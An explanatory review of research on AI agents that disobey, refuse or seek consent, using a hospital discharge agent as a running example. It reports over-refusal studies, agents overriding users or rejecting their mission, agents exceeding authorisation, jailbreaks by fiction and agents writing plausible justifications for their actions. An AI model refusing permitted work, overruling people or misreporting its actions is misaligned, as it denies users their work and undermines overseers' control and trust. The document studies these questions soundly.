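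Timing is also a problem, because a court hears both sides for days or weeks after the event, whereas the agent has one worried caller and perhaps a minute. Singh and Singh propose writing the agent's reasoning as an argument open to challenge. In this argument, the agent ought to protect its client's interest, deviating from a certain norm would protect it, and so the agent should deviate. The conclusion stands only if it survives "critical questions", including the three above. For difficult cases, they suggest asking a person.

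An agent that deviates owes the others an explanation. After the call, the discharge agent should tell the doctor, and later the patient, what it disclosed, to whom and why, so that they can contest it. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues describe an institution that records every breach, including those it excuses. It waives the penalty only if the justification bears on the breach, fits the account of events and does not contradict reliable evidence. If the justification fails, the institution treats the case as direct disobedience unless another category fits. The design is conceptual and has not been tested empirically. Evidence needs particular care with language models, because they can write a plausible justification for almost anything they have done. The hospital should check the agent's explanation against records that the agent cannot edit, such as the telephone log.

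### The guide dog as a model

A guide dog may refuse a blind person's command to go forward because a car is coming. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience, and *R-HTN* (2026) cites Ira Chaleff's description of it as "pause and assess". In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that AI teammates need the same ability, because a team gains little from a member that can only obey.

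Mirsky distinguishes intelligent disobedience from Briggs and Scheutz's command rejection, which concerns a single order. An intelligently disobedient agent also considers the plan that the order belongs to. A guide robot that could safely take the next turn might still propose another route because the turn leads towards a crossing its handler cannot manage. On the ward, the nurse might ask the agent to book a car for noon, and the booking passes all five checks. But if the doctor will not be in to approve the new insulin dose until one, the agent should point this out and suggest two o'clock.

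The underlying model, by Mirsky and Peter Stone, has five steps. The agent holds standing objectives, such as keeping the handler safe, interprets the immediate instruction, and infers how the handler plans to achieve it. It then checks whether that plan is consistent with the objectives. If not, it mediates by asking a question, proposing an alternative or, if necessary, overriding the command.

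How far the agent may go depends on how much autonomy it already has. Mirsky adapts the levels used for self-driving cars:

| Level of autonomy | What the agent does | Mirsky's example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| L0: none | Follows a fixed sequence | None intended; a factory arm with a faulty motor only looks disobedient |
| L1: support | Suggests, while the person decides | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction |
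| L2: occasional | Handles well-defined subtasks | A robot vacuum cleaner refuses to continue because a small animal is in its path |
| L3: limited | Acts alone in some conditions and can hand back control | A surgical robot pauses a person's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| L4: full, under constraints | Acts alone, but people can override it | A warehouse robot enters a restricted safety zone in an emergency |
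| L5: full | Acts alone in all conditions | A digital farm manager switches to a crop outside its mission |

A guide dog that refuses to cross is at L2, and one that pulls its handler away from an obstacle is at L3. The ends of the scale are less clear. Mirsky writes that at L1 the user still decides whether to accept a correction, but the grammar checker in the example overrules the user. At L5, the agent rejects the mission itself, unlike the guide dog, which disobeys to keep its handler safe. Mirsky considered disobedience at L4 and above largely technically infeasible. Agents have since exceeded their authorisation in practice, though this is hardly the kind of disobedience Mirsky meant.

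Mirsky wants research to begin with cases that meet three conditions: the agent and its teammates fully share a mission, the agent's freedom to act has clear boundaries, and human designers keep ultimate control. The discharge agent fails the first condition because the hospital needs the bed and the patient may want to stay another night.

The guide dog is also an unusually easy case because it mostly has to recognise immediate physical danger, and its basic response, standing still, rarely makes things worse. But an agent that does nothing while the daughter is on the phone may do serious harm.

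### Objections, and how to refuse safely

Agents sometimes refuse when they should obey. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier test in which one Llama 3.1 model had the lowest rate of invented answers but wrongly refused about 57% of answerable questions. That model is now old, but the trade-off also appears in *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025), which simulates robots learning when to reject risky commands. With familiar simulated partners, four versions of the robot refused 14 to 17 times per episode, and under 2% of risky commands ended in harm. With unfamiliar partners and more noise, they refused 26 to 31 times, yet 8% to 11% of risky commands ended in harm. Some of these conditions were riskier, so some of the extra refusals may have been right, but the robots also became worse at telling which commands to refuse.

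Unpredictability is a separate problem, because a team can work around a colleague's refusals only if it knows roughly when to expect them. Dignum and Dignum describe asking a language-model agent twice to book flights for a conference. The first time, it books a return flight after the last session. The second time, it books one on the morning of the last day because that flight is on sale. Such an agent could be just as inconsistent about when it objects. Mirsky adds that users already get language models to bypass their safeguards by presenting harmful requests as fiction. If an agent is able to disobey, users might also persuade it to disobey its own safety rules.

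An agent can also be consistent and correct about the facts without being entitled to make the decision. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell et al., 2026) gives the examples of a household robot that won't bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic, and a medical robot that rejects a risky approach the surgeon thinks necessary. Both robots may have assessed the danger accurately, but the owner should decide how much risk to accept in the first case, and the patient should decide on the surgeon's advice in the second.

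Most of these worries matter less if the agent refuses only by not acting. Dignum and Dignum point out that an unwanted action can be worse than no action, because other agents build on it and somebody then has to work out what to undo. When an agent stops and says so, the user can deal with the problem at once. The nurse loses a few minutes if the discharge agent wrongly refuses to send the letter, but if it wrongly overrules her and writes to someone else, nobody may notice until morning.

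Where delay does harm, an agent that stops also has to pass the matter to a person and make sure that someone has taken it on. That person needs the reason for the refusal. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues consider refusal without reasons pointless, and they ask for evidence that depends on the grounds for refusing. An agent that could not do the task should report what it tried, and one that cites a norm should state the norm and why it exists.

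Under this proposal, people could override some refusals. Nobody could override a refusal when the task is impossible or when obeying would endanger others. People could override it when only the person giving the order is at risk, and also when the order is illegal or unethical, provided they have the authority, understand the breach and accept liability. If the agent refused to protect itself from damage or to work efficiently, they could override it in an emergency.

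The category of illegal and unethical orders seems far too permissive. One of the paper's examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails, but under this scheme its user could apparently force it to send them by accepting liability. The scheme gives bystanders special protection because they have not consented to the danger, but fraud victims haven't consented either. On the ward, the nurse cannot waive the patient's privacy by offering to take the blame. It would be better to let only the person whose interest the norm protects, or someone entitled to act for them, set it aside.

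### How people react when an agent refuses

In a study for their simulation, Kuzmenko and Shvai showed 54 people, mostly young and based in Ukraine, ten short scenarios with clearly risky commands. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate above its rated capacity. For each scenario, participants saw a randomly chosen response in which the robot obeyed, refused while expressing concern about harm, or refused and offered a safer alternative, such as fetching a dolly. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 2.84 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused with concern and 6.20 when it offered an alternative.

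People in the study evidently did not want a robot that obeyed dangerous orders. But every refusal in the study was correct, so the results can't show how much a mistaken refusal would reduce trust. Nobody rated a bare "no" either, so the wording of the refusals may have had little effect on the high scores.

Nahar and colleagues got a much less favourable result with 599 participants, each of whom evaluated 18 responses from an AI system to general questions on subjects such as health and law. Some answers were correct and others were false. Depending on the group, the system refused never, occasionally or often, and it either gave a reason (too little or conflicting information) or gave none. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Giving a reason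 raised satisfaction only when refusals were infrequent. Participants did not consider the other answers of a system that sometimes refused more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

These were refusals to answer rather than to act, and a false answer probably did the participants no harm. Kuzmenko and Shvai's scenarios, by contrast, described the danger. The nurse's situation is between the two. She can see that the letter is late, but not the leak that the refusal prevented. If a developer trained the discharge agent on her satisfaction ratings, it might well learn to send the letter.

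## How consent is requested, given and withdrawn

The discharge agent refuses to send the full letter because nobody has recorded the patient's consent. If she wakes up and agrees, the agent may send her daughter the same letter, including the sentence about insulin. An agent that relies on such agreement must be able to determine what counts as consent, what it covers and when it ends.

### Why a yes changes what is allowed

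Singh borrows the phrase "moral magic" for the way consent makes an otherwise wrongful act legitimate. Consent distinguishes borrowing from stealing, for example. It exempts a particular person from the rule against taking other people's things, but everyone else remains bound by it.

Philosophers disagree about what consent is. Attitudinalists hold that it is a mental state, so the patient consents once she has decided that her daughter may know, even if she tells nobody. Communicationists hold that it is an act, such as saying yes or signing a form. Singh argues that the mental view doesn't explain how a private decision can give somebody else permission, and that the communicative view doesn't easily account for mistakes, as when a patient ticks the wrong box.

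Larry Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing and culpability helps with such cases. A person does wrong by harming someone without their real, mental consent, and is culpable for acting without believing that they have consented. If the patient ticks the wrong box and the nurse sends the letter in good faith, the nurse wrongs her but is not culpable. If the nurse sends it without asking, and the patient had privately decided to allow it, the nurse is culpable but has not wronged her.

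Apeiron and colleagues take a hybrid view in which consent requires both the mental state and the act. They add that when consent is given by an act, only another act can change or end it, so that both sides always know what consent is in force. A patient who regrets consenting but says nothing has therefore not withdrawn her consent. This rule is fair to an agent that cannot read minds, but it puts the burden of speaking up on the patient, who may be tired, embarrassed or unsure whom to tell.

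### When a yes is valid

A form can carry a signature and still not amount to consent. Singh groups the conditions for valid consent under the three kinds of validity that he and Amika Singh later applied to breaches of norms:

- Objective: others can observe the consent, and nobody has coerced the person into giving it.
- Subjective: the person is mentally fit, understands and intends the consent, is paying attention, and has true beliefs that include the relevant facts.
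- Practical: the law allows the person to consent (some consents have a minimum age), and the party receiving consent neither dominates nor misleads them.

Waking the patient at midnight to ask about the letter would probably fail the attention condition, and perhaps the fitness condition if she has taken strong painkillers. Asking her at seven in the morning would be better, but the power condition would still be a problem. In Singh's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the person consenting must not be under the other party's power or influence. Read literally, this would invalidate almost every consent a patient gives a hospital, since the hospital controls her bed, meals and pain relief. A more workable reading is that she must lose nothing by refusing, and must know this.

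Singh acknowledges that an agent cannot detect some of these conditions with a sensor or establish them just by asking, because someone who isn't paying attention will often say they are. He concludes that the agent would need an extensive dialogue with the person.

Since the 1960s, computing has largely followed the doctrine of notice and choice, under which a company tells people what it will do with their data and asks them to agree. Singh objects that people accept whatever terms appear, because the terms are complicated and not open to negotiation. A click on "I agree" can be observed, but it is weak evidence that the person understood the terms or had a real choice. Singh wants agents to obtain consent explicitly but without tedium, and leaves the method to future research.

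### A consent in five parts

Apeiron, Dell'Anna and their co-authors took up Singh's proposal and wrote down a formal model. They define consent as an action that removes the consequences of infringing a norm that protects someone's "sovereignty", provided that the infringement has a purpose and meets certain conditions. Sovereignty here covers a person's body, belongings and knowledge, as far as legal and moral rights protect them. The model should capture four features of consent between people:

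- Behaviour: consent requires an act. Apeiron and colleagues ask whether it is still an offence to take a suitcase from an airport if its owner has abandoned it only in their mind.
- Uniqueness: each consent belongs to a specific agent, action, goal and set of norms, and changing any of them makes it a new consent. An online shop goes beyond its customer's consent if it works out from her purchases that she is pregnant and starts recommending baby products.
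- Feasibility: the receiver must be able to reach the goal under the agreed norms. An owner who lets a friend ride a motorcycle that the owner knows to be broken has not met this condition.
- Temporality: consent does not lapse merely because time passes. A parent who lets a child drive the car still consents after falling asleep.

A consent instance, meaning one particular consent, is then a tuple of five elements:

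⟨G, R, N, g, t⟩

G gives consent, R receives it, N is the set of norms they have agreed on, g is R's stated goal, and t is the action for which R needs consent. The action is a pair ⟨p, r⟩, where p is its effect and r is the resource it uses or affects.

When R has asked for consent, N must contain at least one authorisation and one commitment:

- Authorisation: ⟨G, R, c, ⟨p, r⟩⟩. G allows R to perform the action while condition c holds. The condition has the form c_det ∧ ¬c_exp, so the permission starts when c_det becomes true and ends when c_exp does.
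- Commitment: ⟨R, G, p, g⟩. Once R has brought about p, it owes G the goal g.

The two sides can add other norms. For instance, someone who lends a car for moving house can forbid the borrower to park it in a dangerous street.

Unlike a bare permission, a required commitment makes the receiver state what it wants the resource for, but it also obliges the receiver to carry out that purpose. If a friend borrows a car to move house, learns on the way that the new flat has fallen through, and brings the car back, most owners would not feel cheated, yet in the model the friend has broken the commitment. The receiver does not have to make a commitment when the owner offers consent without being asked, because it then needs no stated goal.

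### The Facebook photo tags

Apeiron and colleagues test the model on a case from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI. The first version of Facebook's Tag Suggestions proposed names for the faces in users' photos. It allegedly also stored biometric data from the photos without consent, which would violate Illinois law.

In the model, the user gives consent and Facebook receives it. The action is scanning a photo, and the stated goal is to suggest a tag. The authorisation begins when the user uploads the photo and ends if the user deletes the account. Once Facebook has scanned the photo, it owes the user a suggestion.

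A separate set of norms, L, holds for the system as a whole. It forbids Facebook from scanning users' photos, storing biometric data from them or deleting accounts. The user's consent changes L only by permitting the scan. The ban on storing biometric data remains, so Facebook violated L if it stored the data.

We can tell that storing faces without permission is forbidden without using the formalism. The formalism helps separate consent to scanning from consent to storing, which a single "I agree" button can easily combine.

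### From request to result

Four algorithms apply the model. To illustrate them in order, suppose the discharge agent sent only the short letter overnight and wants to tell the daughter about the insulin before her mother goes home at eleven.

The agent first checks whether it needs consent, using Algorithm 1 to look up who owns the resource. If the agent owned the resource or already had an authorisation for this action, it could go ahead. But the information about insulin belongs to the patient, who has given no authorisation, so the algorithm returns the patient as the person to ask.

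Algorithm 2 then opens a consent instance with no norms and starts a negotiation in which the agent states its goal. At seven the agent explains that it wants the daughter to know about the insulin so that she can have it ready by the evening. The patient agrees, on the condition that the doctor confirms the dose first and that the letter doesn't mention her biopsy. They also agree that the authorisation ends when the patient leaves the ward, because she can then speak for herself.

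Algorithm 3 combines these two steps and adds the agreed norms to L, where the agent will find them the next time it checks. Before the negotiation, the algorithm also chooses which goal the agent will state. The stated goal may differ from the agent's real one, so the model allows for a dishonest receiver.

Algorithm 4 monitors the consent from then on. A consent instance has seven possible states, five of which are final:

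| State | When a consent is in this state | Facebook | The ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | The two sides are discussing the norms | Facebook asks to scan a photo in order to suggest a tag and collect biometric data | The agent asks whether it may tell the daughter about the insulin |
| Deferred (final) | They reach no agreement | The user refuses the biometric part, and Facebook insists on it | The patient says no |
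| Active | They have agreed, and the norms apply | Facebook accepts scanning for tags only | The patient agrees on her conditions |
| Unrealised (final) | The authorisation ends before the receiver uses it | The user deletes the account before the scan | The patient leaves before the doctor confirms the dose |
| Renegotiate (final) | Either side withdraws | The user changes the settings before the scan | The patient decides to tell her daughter herself |
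| Violated (final) | Someone breaks an agreed norm | Facebook scans the photo but suggests no tag | The letter mentions the biopsy |
| Honoured (final) | Both sides have fulfilled every agreed norm | Facebook scans the photo, suggests a tag and stores no biometric data | The daughter learns about the insulin and not about the biopsy |

If all goes well, the doctor confirms the dose at nine, the agent sends the letter at five past nine, the daughter reads it at ten, and the consent's final status is "honoured".

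The name "Deferred" is misleading because it covers a flat refusal as well as a postponed decision. An agent that took it to mean "ask again later" would keep asking a patient who had refused.

### Where the model goes wrong

The algorithms would not guarantee that outcome. A commitment in the model has no deadline, and it counts as violated whenever p is true and the goal is not. At five past nine, the agent has sent the letter but the daughter hasn't read it. If the monitor runs before ten, it marks the consent as violated. That state is final, so the consent stays violated even after she reads the letter. The result therefore depends on how often the monitor checks. Facebook has the same problem, because it has to scan a photo before it can suggest a tag. Adding a deadline to the commitment, such as eleven o'clock, would fix this.

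Withdrawal is also unreliable. Algorithm 4 tests for it last, after checking whether the consent has expired, been broken or been fulfilled. Suppose the patient withdraws consent at 9:04, the agent sends the letter at 9:05, and her daughter reads it at once, all before the monitor's next run. The monitor then finds every agreed norm satisfied and records the consent as fulfilled rather than withdrawn. The test for withdrawal should come first, and the agent should repeat it immediately before sending the letter.

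Algorithm 1 checks for existing consent to an action without considering the goal. While the patient's consent is active, the hospital might want the agent to send her daughter the same information to sell her a home-care package. The algorithm would find an authorisation for the action and treat new consent as unnecessary. This contradicts the requirement that each consent belongs to one goal. Including the goal in the check would solve the problem for honest receivers, but an agent could still state one goal and pursue another.

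The monitor checks only the norms in N, the ones agreed for a given consent, but in the Facebook case the ban on storing biometric data is in L. When Facebook agrees not to collect biometric data, Apeiron and colleagues revise the stated goal to match but leave N unchanged. If Facebook then scanned the photo, suggested a tag and stored the biometric data anyway, Algorithm 4 would apparently mark the consent as honoured, even though this is the incident the model is meant to explain. The two sides could prevent this by writing the ban into N, as the model allows.

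Each of these problems can be fixed in a line or two, but the assumption that each resource has a single owner, which Apeiron and colleagues make for simplicity, is harder to fix. In the Facebook example, the person who uploads the photo consents to the scan, but the faces in it may belong to friends, who have rights over their own biometric data. The model therefore doesn't cover the group photo that Singh used to motivate his account of consent. The three theories discussed in *A Review of the Consent Management Literature* have the same gap, since they all concern individual rather than collective consent. If five people appear in a photo and one objects, it isn't obvious whether the other four may share it, crop it or blur a face.

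The model also doesn't specify how consent is negotiated, which could be through a conversation or a web form. The algorithm uses only the result, so a yes mumbled at midnight would produce the same active consent as a considered one at seven. Nearly all of Singh's conditions would therefore have to be checked during the negotiation, including whether the patient was awake, understood the question and felt free to refuse.

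Apeiron and colleagues had neither built the model into a working multi-agent system nor tested it with users. A master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Operationalizing Consent as an Abstraction for Responsible Autonomy in Sociotechnical Systems*, went on to simulate agents that share resources under the model. It used three agent personas and varied their sensitivity to consent to see the effects on each persona and on the whole system. It also examined whether language models could reason with the consent model. According to the abstract, they could, but it gives no figures, so it is hard to say how well the model performed. Simulations of this kind can show what happens when all the agents become more or less careful about consent, but not whether the agents' idea of consent matches a patient's. Apeiron plans to investigate that question in a user study.

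### Whether people want agents to ask

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, a survey of more than a thousand people in several regions of the world, around eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics, even if this makes the agents slower. But saying in a survey that you would accept a delay is easier than accepting one, and the published summary doesn't explain how the organisation chose its participants.

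*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) covered a wider range of tasks in an online survey with 289 US responses. Willingness to delegate depended heavily on the task. People who trusted the AI system more, had used one for the task before or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who feared losing something personally fulfilling wanted less. In their written answers, respondents were often happy to let the system do much of the work as long as they kept oversight, approval or the final decision.

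The trouble is that people asked too often stop reading. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recalls two findings that predate today's agents: few users pay attention to the permission screens they see when installing an app, and people accept consent dialogs out of habit when they look familiar. Agents make the problem worse because they do so much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the agent's actions went through on automatic approval, in some cases because the user had switched on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything. The alternative could be hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough, for instance because it showed a command and not what the command would do to the files.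 (The two groups overlap.)

One way to have an agent ask for consent less often is to run it in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it may act freely. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut requests for permission in its programming agent, Claude Code, by 84%. Sandboxes suit programming because most mistakes stay inside the sandbox until somebody publishes the code. They are of little use to the discharge agent, whose important actions are messages to the outside world.

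Another option is to have a second language model approve or reject each action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer this as the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users may have little or no control over the reviewer. An automated reviewer can judge whether a letter looks risky, but it cannot consent to sending it, because the information belongs to the patient.

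People can also answer some questions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants could tell an assistant to do something automatically, ask first, or never do it. The examples included paying a small fee needed to finish a task and reading private messages that nobody had asked the assistant to open. A hospital could offer the patient a similar choice on admission, with separate answers for her medication, her diagnosis and her travel arrangements. This would spare her most of the questions, but each answer would cover more, so she would know less about what she was agreeing to. It also departs from Apeiron and colleagues' requirement that every consent be tied to one action and one goal.

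A standing permission also covers only what an agent may do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, found that they care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can find out afterwards what happened. Time and fatigue affected how closely they watched the agent. An agent that learned from past approvals could therefore infer a preference when the person had stopped reading the requests.

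On a hospital ward, it seems sensible for the agent to ask for a patient's consent only before disclosures that cannot be undone. It can choose a transport firm without asking her, but it should ask once before sharing information about her insulin, when she is alert enough to refuse.

### Consent passed from one agent to another

Consent is harder to handle when one agent receives it and another acts on it. In an example from Apeiron, a person consents to their agent sending meeting invitations for them and passing this consent to other agents, which may forward the invitations. One of those agents then invites someone the person doesn't want there. Apeiron raises the questions of where one consent ends and another begins, and whether the person has given up the right to decide who comes.

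On a strict reading of the model, a consent names its receiver and no other agent can use it, so each forwarding agent would need a new one. The person would then control the guest list but get a consent request for every invitation, which they had wanted an agent to help them avoid.

The person could instead consent to forwarding within limits. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that permissions become narrower each time an agent passes on a task. The first agent might be allowed to invite anyone in the company, and the next agent only members of one department. This helps only if the limits exclude the guests the person doesn't want. Someone might agree to forwarding without considering that an agent could invite a colleague they are suing. Theories of consent disagree about whether that person consented to the invitation. A communicationist can point to the permission as stated, while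 an attitudinalist would doubt that the person consented to that guest.

In *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, Haklidir (2026) studies the same problem for robots that hand tasks to one another. His consent record includes the permitted actions, the places, a period of validity, any exclusions, and whether anyone may pass the consent on, which is "no" unless the person says otherwise. It leaves out the purpose, which Apeiron and colleagues consider essential.

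The two models also differ on how consent changes over time. Apeiron and colleagues hold that consent lasts until some event ends it, while Haklidir treats an old consent as weaker than a fresh one. Both models can handle consent with a stated expiry. When no expiry is stated, Haklidir's view seems safer on a ward, since few patients who let a hospital inform a daughter today would expect it to do so again in three years.

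Haklidir combines four sources of risk into a score between 0 and 1:

Γ = α·(irreversibility) + β·(time since consent) + γ·(number of handovers) + λ·(vagueness of the consent)

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system has to ask the person again or call in someone to check. In his example, a patient agrees that a robot nurse may help with "daily care". The robot nurse passes the task of delivering medication to a pharmacy robot, which has a bedside robot administer it three hours after the patient consented. Irreversibility has a weight of 0.4 and the other factors 0.2 each. After weighting, irreversibility adds 0.24 to the score, the three-hour delay 0.075, the number of handovers 0.12 and the vagueness of "daily care" 0.06. The total of 0.495 exceeds the threshold of 0.45, so the robot must ask. Moving a pillow scores only 0.215,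 so the robot goes ahead.

These numbers are illustrations, and Haklidir notes that the weights need empirical work, but better numbers won't fix the problem with the structure. If the robot had administered the medication one hour after the patient's consent instead of three, the score would have been 0.445, just below the threshold. Yet the patient never agreed to medication, and agreeing more recently to "daily care" does not change that. Another part of the framework flags medication as outside the consent, and that flag alone should stop the robot. The marker for passing consent on should have stopped it even earlier, because the example doesn't mention that the patient allowed any handover.

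Haklidir has a sounder rule for actions that nobody can undo, such as a surgical incision. These always require the person's direct consent, whatever the score. He regards physical irreversibility as the main difference between robots and software agents, but the contrast is too sharp, because software agents can also do things that cannot be undone, such as revealing a diagnosis to a patient's daughter.

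Withdrawing consent is difficult for the same reason. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that another agent may keep acting as if the consent were still in force, and that other parties may already have received and stored the data. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists 20 ways in which teams of agents fail. In a related one, an agent loses track of whether an approval or its withdrawal takes effect before or after an action that it cannot reverse. If the patient withdraws consent after the discharge agent has told the transport firm's agent that she is diabetic, the withdrawal has to reach the firm's agent too, and the firm has to delete what it stored.

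*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes that agents record the terms they accept and how they apply them. When one agent calls on another, current protocols can establish who may call which service, but not whether the caller kept to the terms it accepted. The paper distinguishes proof of acceptance, a dated acknowledgement, from proof of adherence, a record for each action of the clause the agent considered and its reasoning. The second kind of record would help the hospital reconstruct what happened, but it does not prove adherence, because an agent can cite the right clause, reason well about it and then do something else.

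An AI agent can also give consent on a person's behalf. Suppose the patient has an assistant on her phone, and it agrees to the discharge agent's request while she is asleep. The model of Apeiron and colleagues allows this, because either party to a consent can be an artificial agent. According to Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, an AI agent has no will of its own under European law and can only express someone else's will, or fail to. The discharge agent would therefore have to find out whether the patient had authorised her assistant to answer questions about her health, and should treat the request as unanswered until it knew.

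## Dividing moral decisions between people and agents

If nobody can find out before morning whether the patient's assistant may answer for her, the content of tonight's letter still has to be decided. The discharge agent or the night nurse could decide, or the hospital could set up its software so that the question never arises.

### Four ways to place a decision

Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, describes four ways to design moral decision-making for an autonomous system:

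- Human control: a person decides. The system may do most of the work under supervision, like an autopilot, or it may watch over the person like a "guardian angel".
- Regulation: the environment keeps the dilemma from arising. On a smart highway, the road infrastructure controls the cars, so no car has to choose whom to hit.
- Artificial moral agent: the machine evaluates the moral consequences of its options and explains its choice in moral terms.
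- Chance: the machine picks at random, on the argument that if both options are wrong, it is better not to choose deliberately.

A person who makes a moral decision must know enough about the situation when they step in. Regulation lets people do the moral reasoning in advance, without hurry, but it covers only the situations they foresaw. A moral agent has to reason as the situation unfolds, with whatever information it has.

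Leaving the patient's privacy to chance would be absurd, but a lottery is a fair way to choose between two patients who are equally ready to go home when there is only one ambulance. Whoever decided to hold the lottery can explain why and answer for it, so Dignum seems wrong to claim that nobody can be accountable or responsible for a random choice.

Dignum wants every such design to satisfy three principles. Accountability means being able to answer for a decision, so people must be able to derive the decision from the system's algorithms and data, including the values and norms it used. Responsibility means being in charge, or causing a success or failure, and it requires a clear chain from the agent's decision to the agent's user, owner, manufacturer and developer. Transparency means that people can inspect the data, the processes and the results.

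With human control, all three fall to the user, and with regulation the institution is accountable and responsible. Dignum is inconsistent about the artificial moral agent. A table lists the system itself as accountable because it can explain its decisions, while the text describes it as responsible but not accountable. The text is easier to defend, because an accountable party owes others an explanation, and a program doesn't owe one just because it can produce one.

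Most real teams mix these designs. On the ward, the records system blocks some disclosures, the agent chooses the wording, and the nurse approves the letter. The nurse acts last, but that doesn't mean she controls the result.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a machine could kill unlawfully and nobody would be held responsible. Keeping a person in the loop doesn't solve this, because someone who has to approve a recommendation without the information to judge it cannot fairly be held responsible for the outcome.

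Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential account in 2018. They started from theories of individual responsibility, which hold that people are in control of what they do only if they can recognise good reasons and act on them. As Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, restates the account, it has two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
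- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system has the mental and physical capacities for that role, and is aware of it and of the responsibility it carries.

One way to check tracking on the ward is to change a fact and see whether the letter changes. The sentence about insulin should appear if the patient consents and disappear if she withdraws her consent. The letter should not change just because the hospital needs her bed sooner. An agent whose template has no space for health data would protect her privacy while she withholds consent, but it would fail the test because the sentence still wouldn't appear once she agreed.

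The tracing condition is harder to satisfy. The nurse with forty letters to approve in an hour knows the patients but has no time to think about them. The engineer who built the agent understands the software but has never seen the ward, and the manager who bought it may not know that it writes to families. Together they have everything the condition requires, but a single person must have all of it. The hospital could meet the condition by giving a senior nurse a manageable number of letters, training on the agent's typical mistakes, and the authority to stop it.

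### Whose reasons count

Tracking is defined in terms of people's "reasons", and Veluwenkamp points out that this word is ambiguous. It can mean a motivating reason, which is a mental state that leads someone to act, or a normative reason, which is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one.

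Much of the literature he reviews describes tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. He considers this a mistake. Theories of individual responsibility hold that drug addicts lack control because they cannot act on their good reasons for stopping, even though they have plenty of motivation. If meaningful human control is appealing because of those theories, it has to be about good reasons too.

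Suppose the nurse on the ward confuses two patients and believes that this one has consented. An agent that tracked her intention would send the full letter, whereas one that tracked the normative reasons would check the record and ask her. So tracking in Veluwenkamp's sense can require the agent to refuse an instruction, although "control" might suggest obedience.

His second argument concerns who is responsible. Supporters of the account have used tracking to identify the responsible person, on the idea that a system is controlled by the people whose reasons it follows. But according to some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, everyone has the same reason to do whatever produces the most happiness. If I should visit my mother because it will make her happy, and not because she is *my* mother, then the reason doesn't belong to me in particular. Philosophers call such reasons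 agent-neutral, as opposed to agent-relative reasons, which depend on who one is. If preventing harm to the patient is an equally good reason for the nurse, the manager and the engineer, then the AI agent's response to that reason doesn't show which of them was in control.

Veluwenkamp offers supporters of this account of control three responses. They can deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but then their account conflicts with many versions of consequentialism. They can define tracking by motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then they lose the support of the theories of individual responsibility. Or they can stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing for that, which he finds the most plausible option.

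A utilitarian might reply that people who share an aim can still have different things to do. The nurse can stop the letter tonight and the engineer cannot, so only she has a reason to stop it. But showing this requires asking who could act and what that person knew, which are questions about tracing, so the reply still leads to Veluwenkamp's preferred option. For a designer, tracking then describes how the agent should behave, and tracing describes what the hospital has to arrange for its staff.

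### Revising the division together

The two conditions can also conflict. To keep tracking people's reasons, an agent must adapt as circumstances change, but if it adapts by itself, the staff may stop understanding what it does, and then tracing fails. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) addresses this by making every such change a joint task.

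Probably neither people nor AI agents could make a team's moral decisions alone. People cannot keep up with a fraud detector that analyses thousands of records every second, and they may get distracted if moral questions rarely come up. AI agents may not understand context well enough to interpret values.

Their framework adapts a control loop from computing in which a program monitors a system, analyses what it finds, plans a change and carries it out. Engineers invented the loop to relieve people of this work, and Jonker and colleagues put people back into it. Person and agent share a knowledge base with three parts: moral principles, judgements about particular cases, and background theories. The parts come from wide reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls, in which people go back and forth between principles and judgements, adjusting either one until they fit. On the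 ward, the loop might run like this:

1. Monitor: the agent reports that it left the family without medical instructions in 14 of last month's discharges. A nurse adds that two of those families rang in a panic.
2. Analyse: the agent explains that it found no recorded consent in those cases. The nurse explains that nobody asks patients who arrive at night.
3. Plan: they decide that staff will ask about family contact on the morning after admission, who will do it, and which figures would show that it works. They log their reasoning, and a person has to approve the final decision.
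4. Execute: the ward makes the change, and both sides watch whether the change itself causes trouble.

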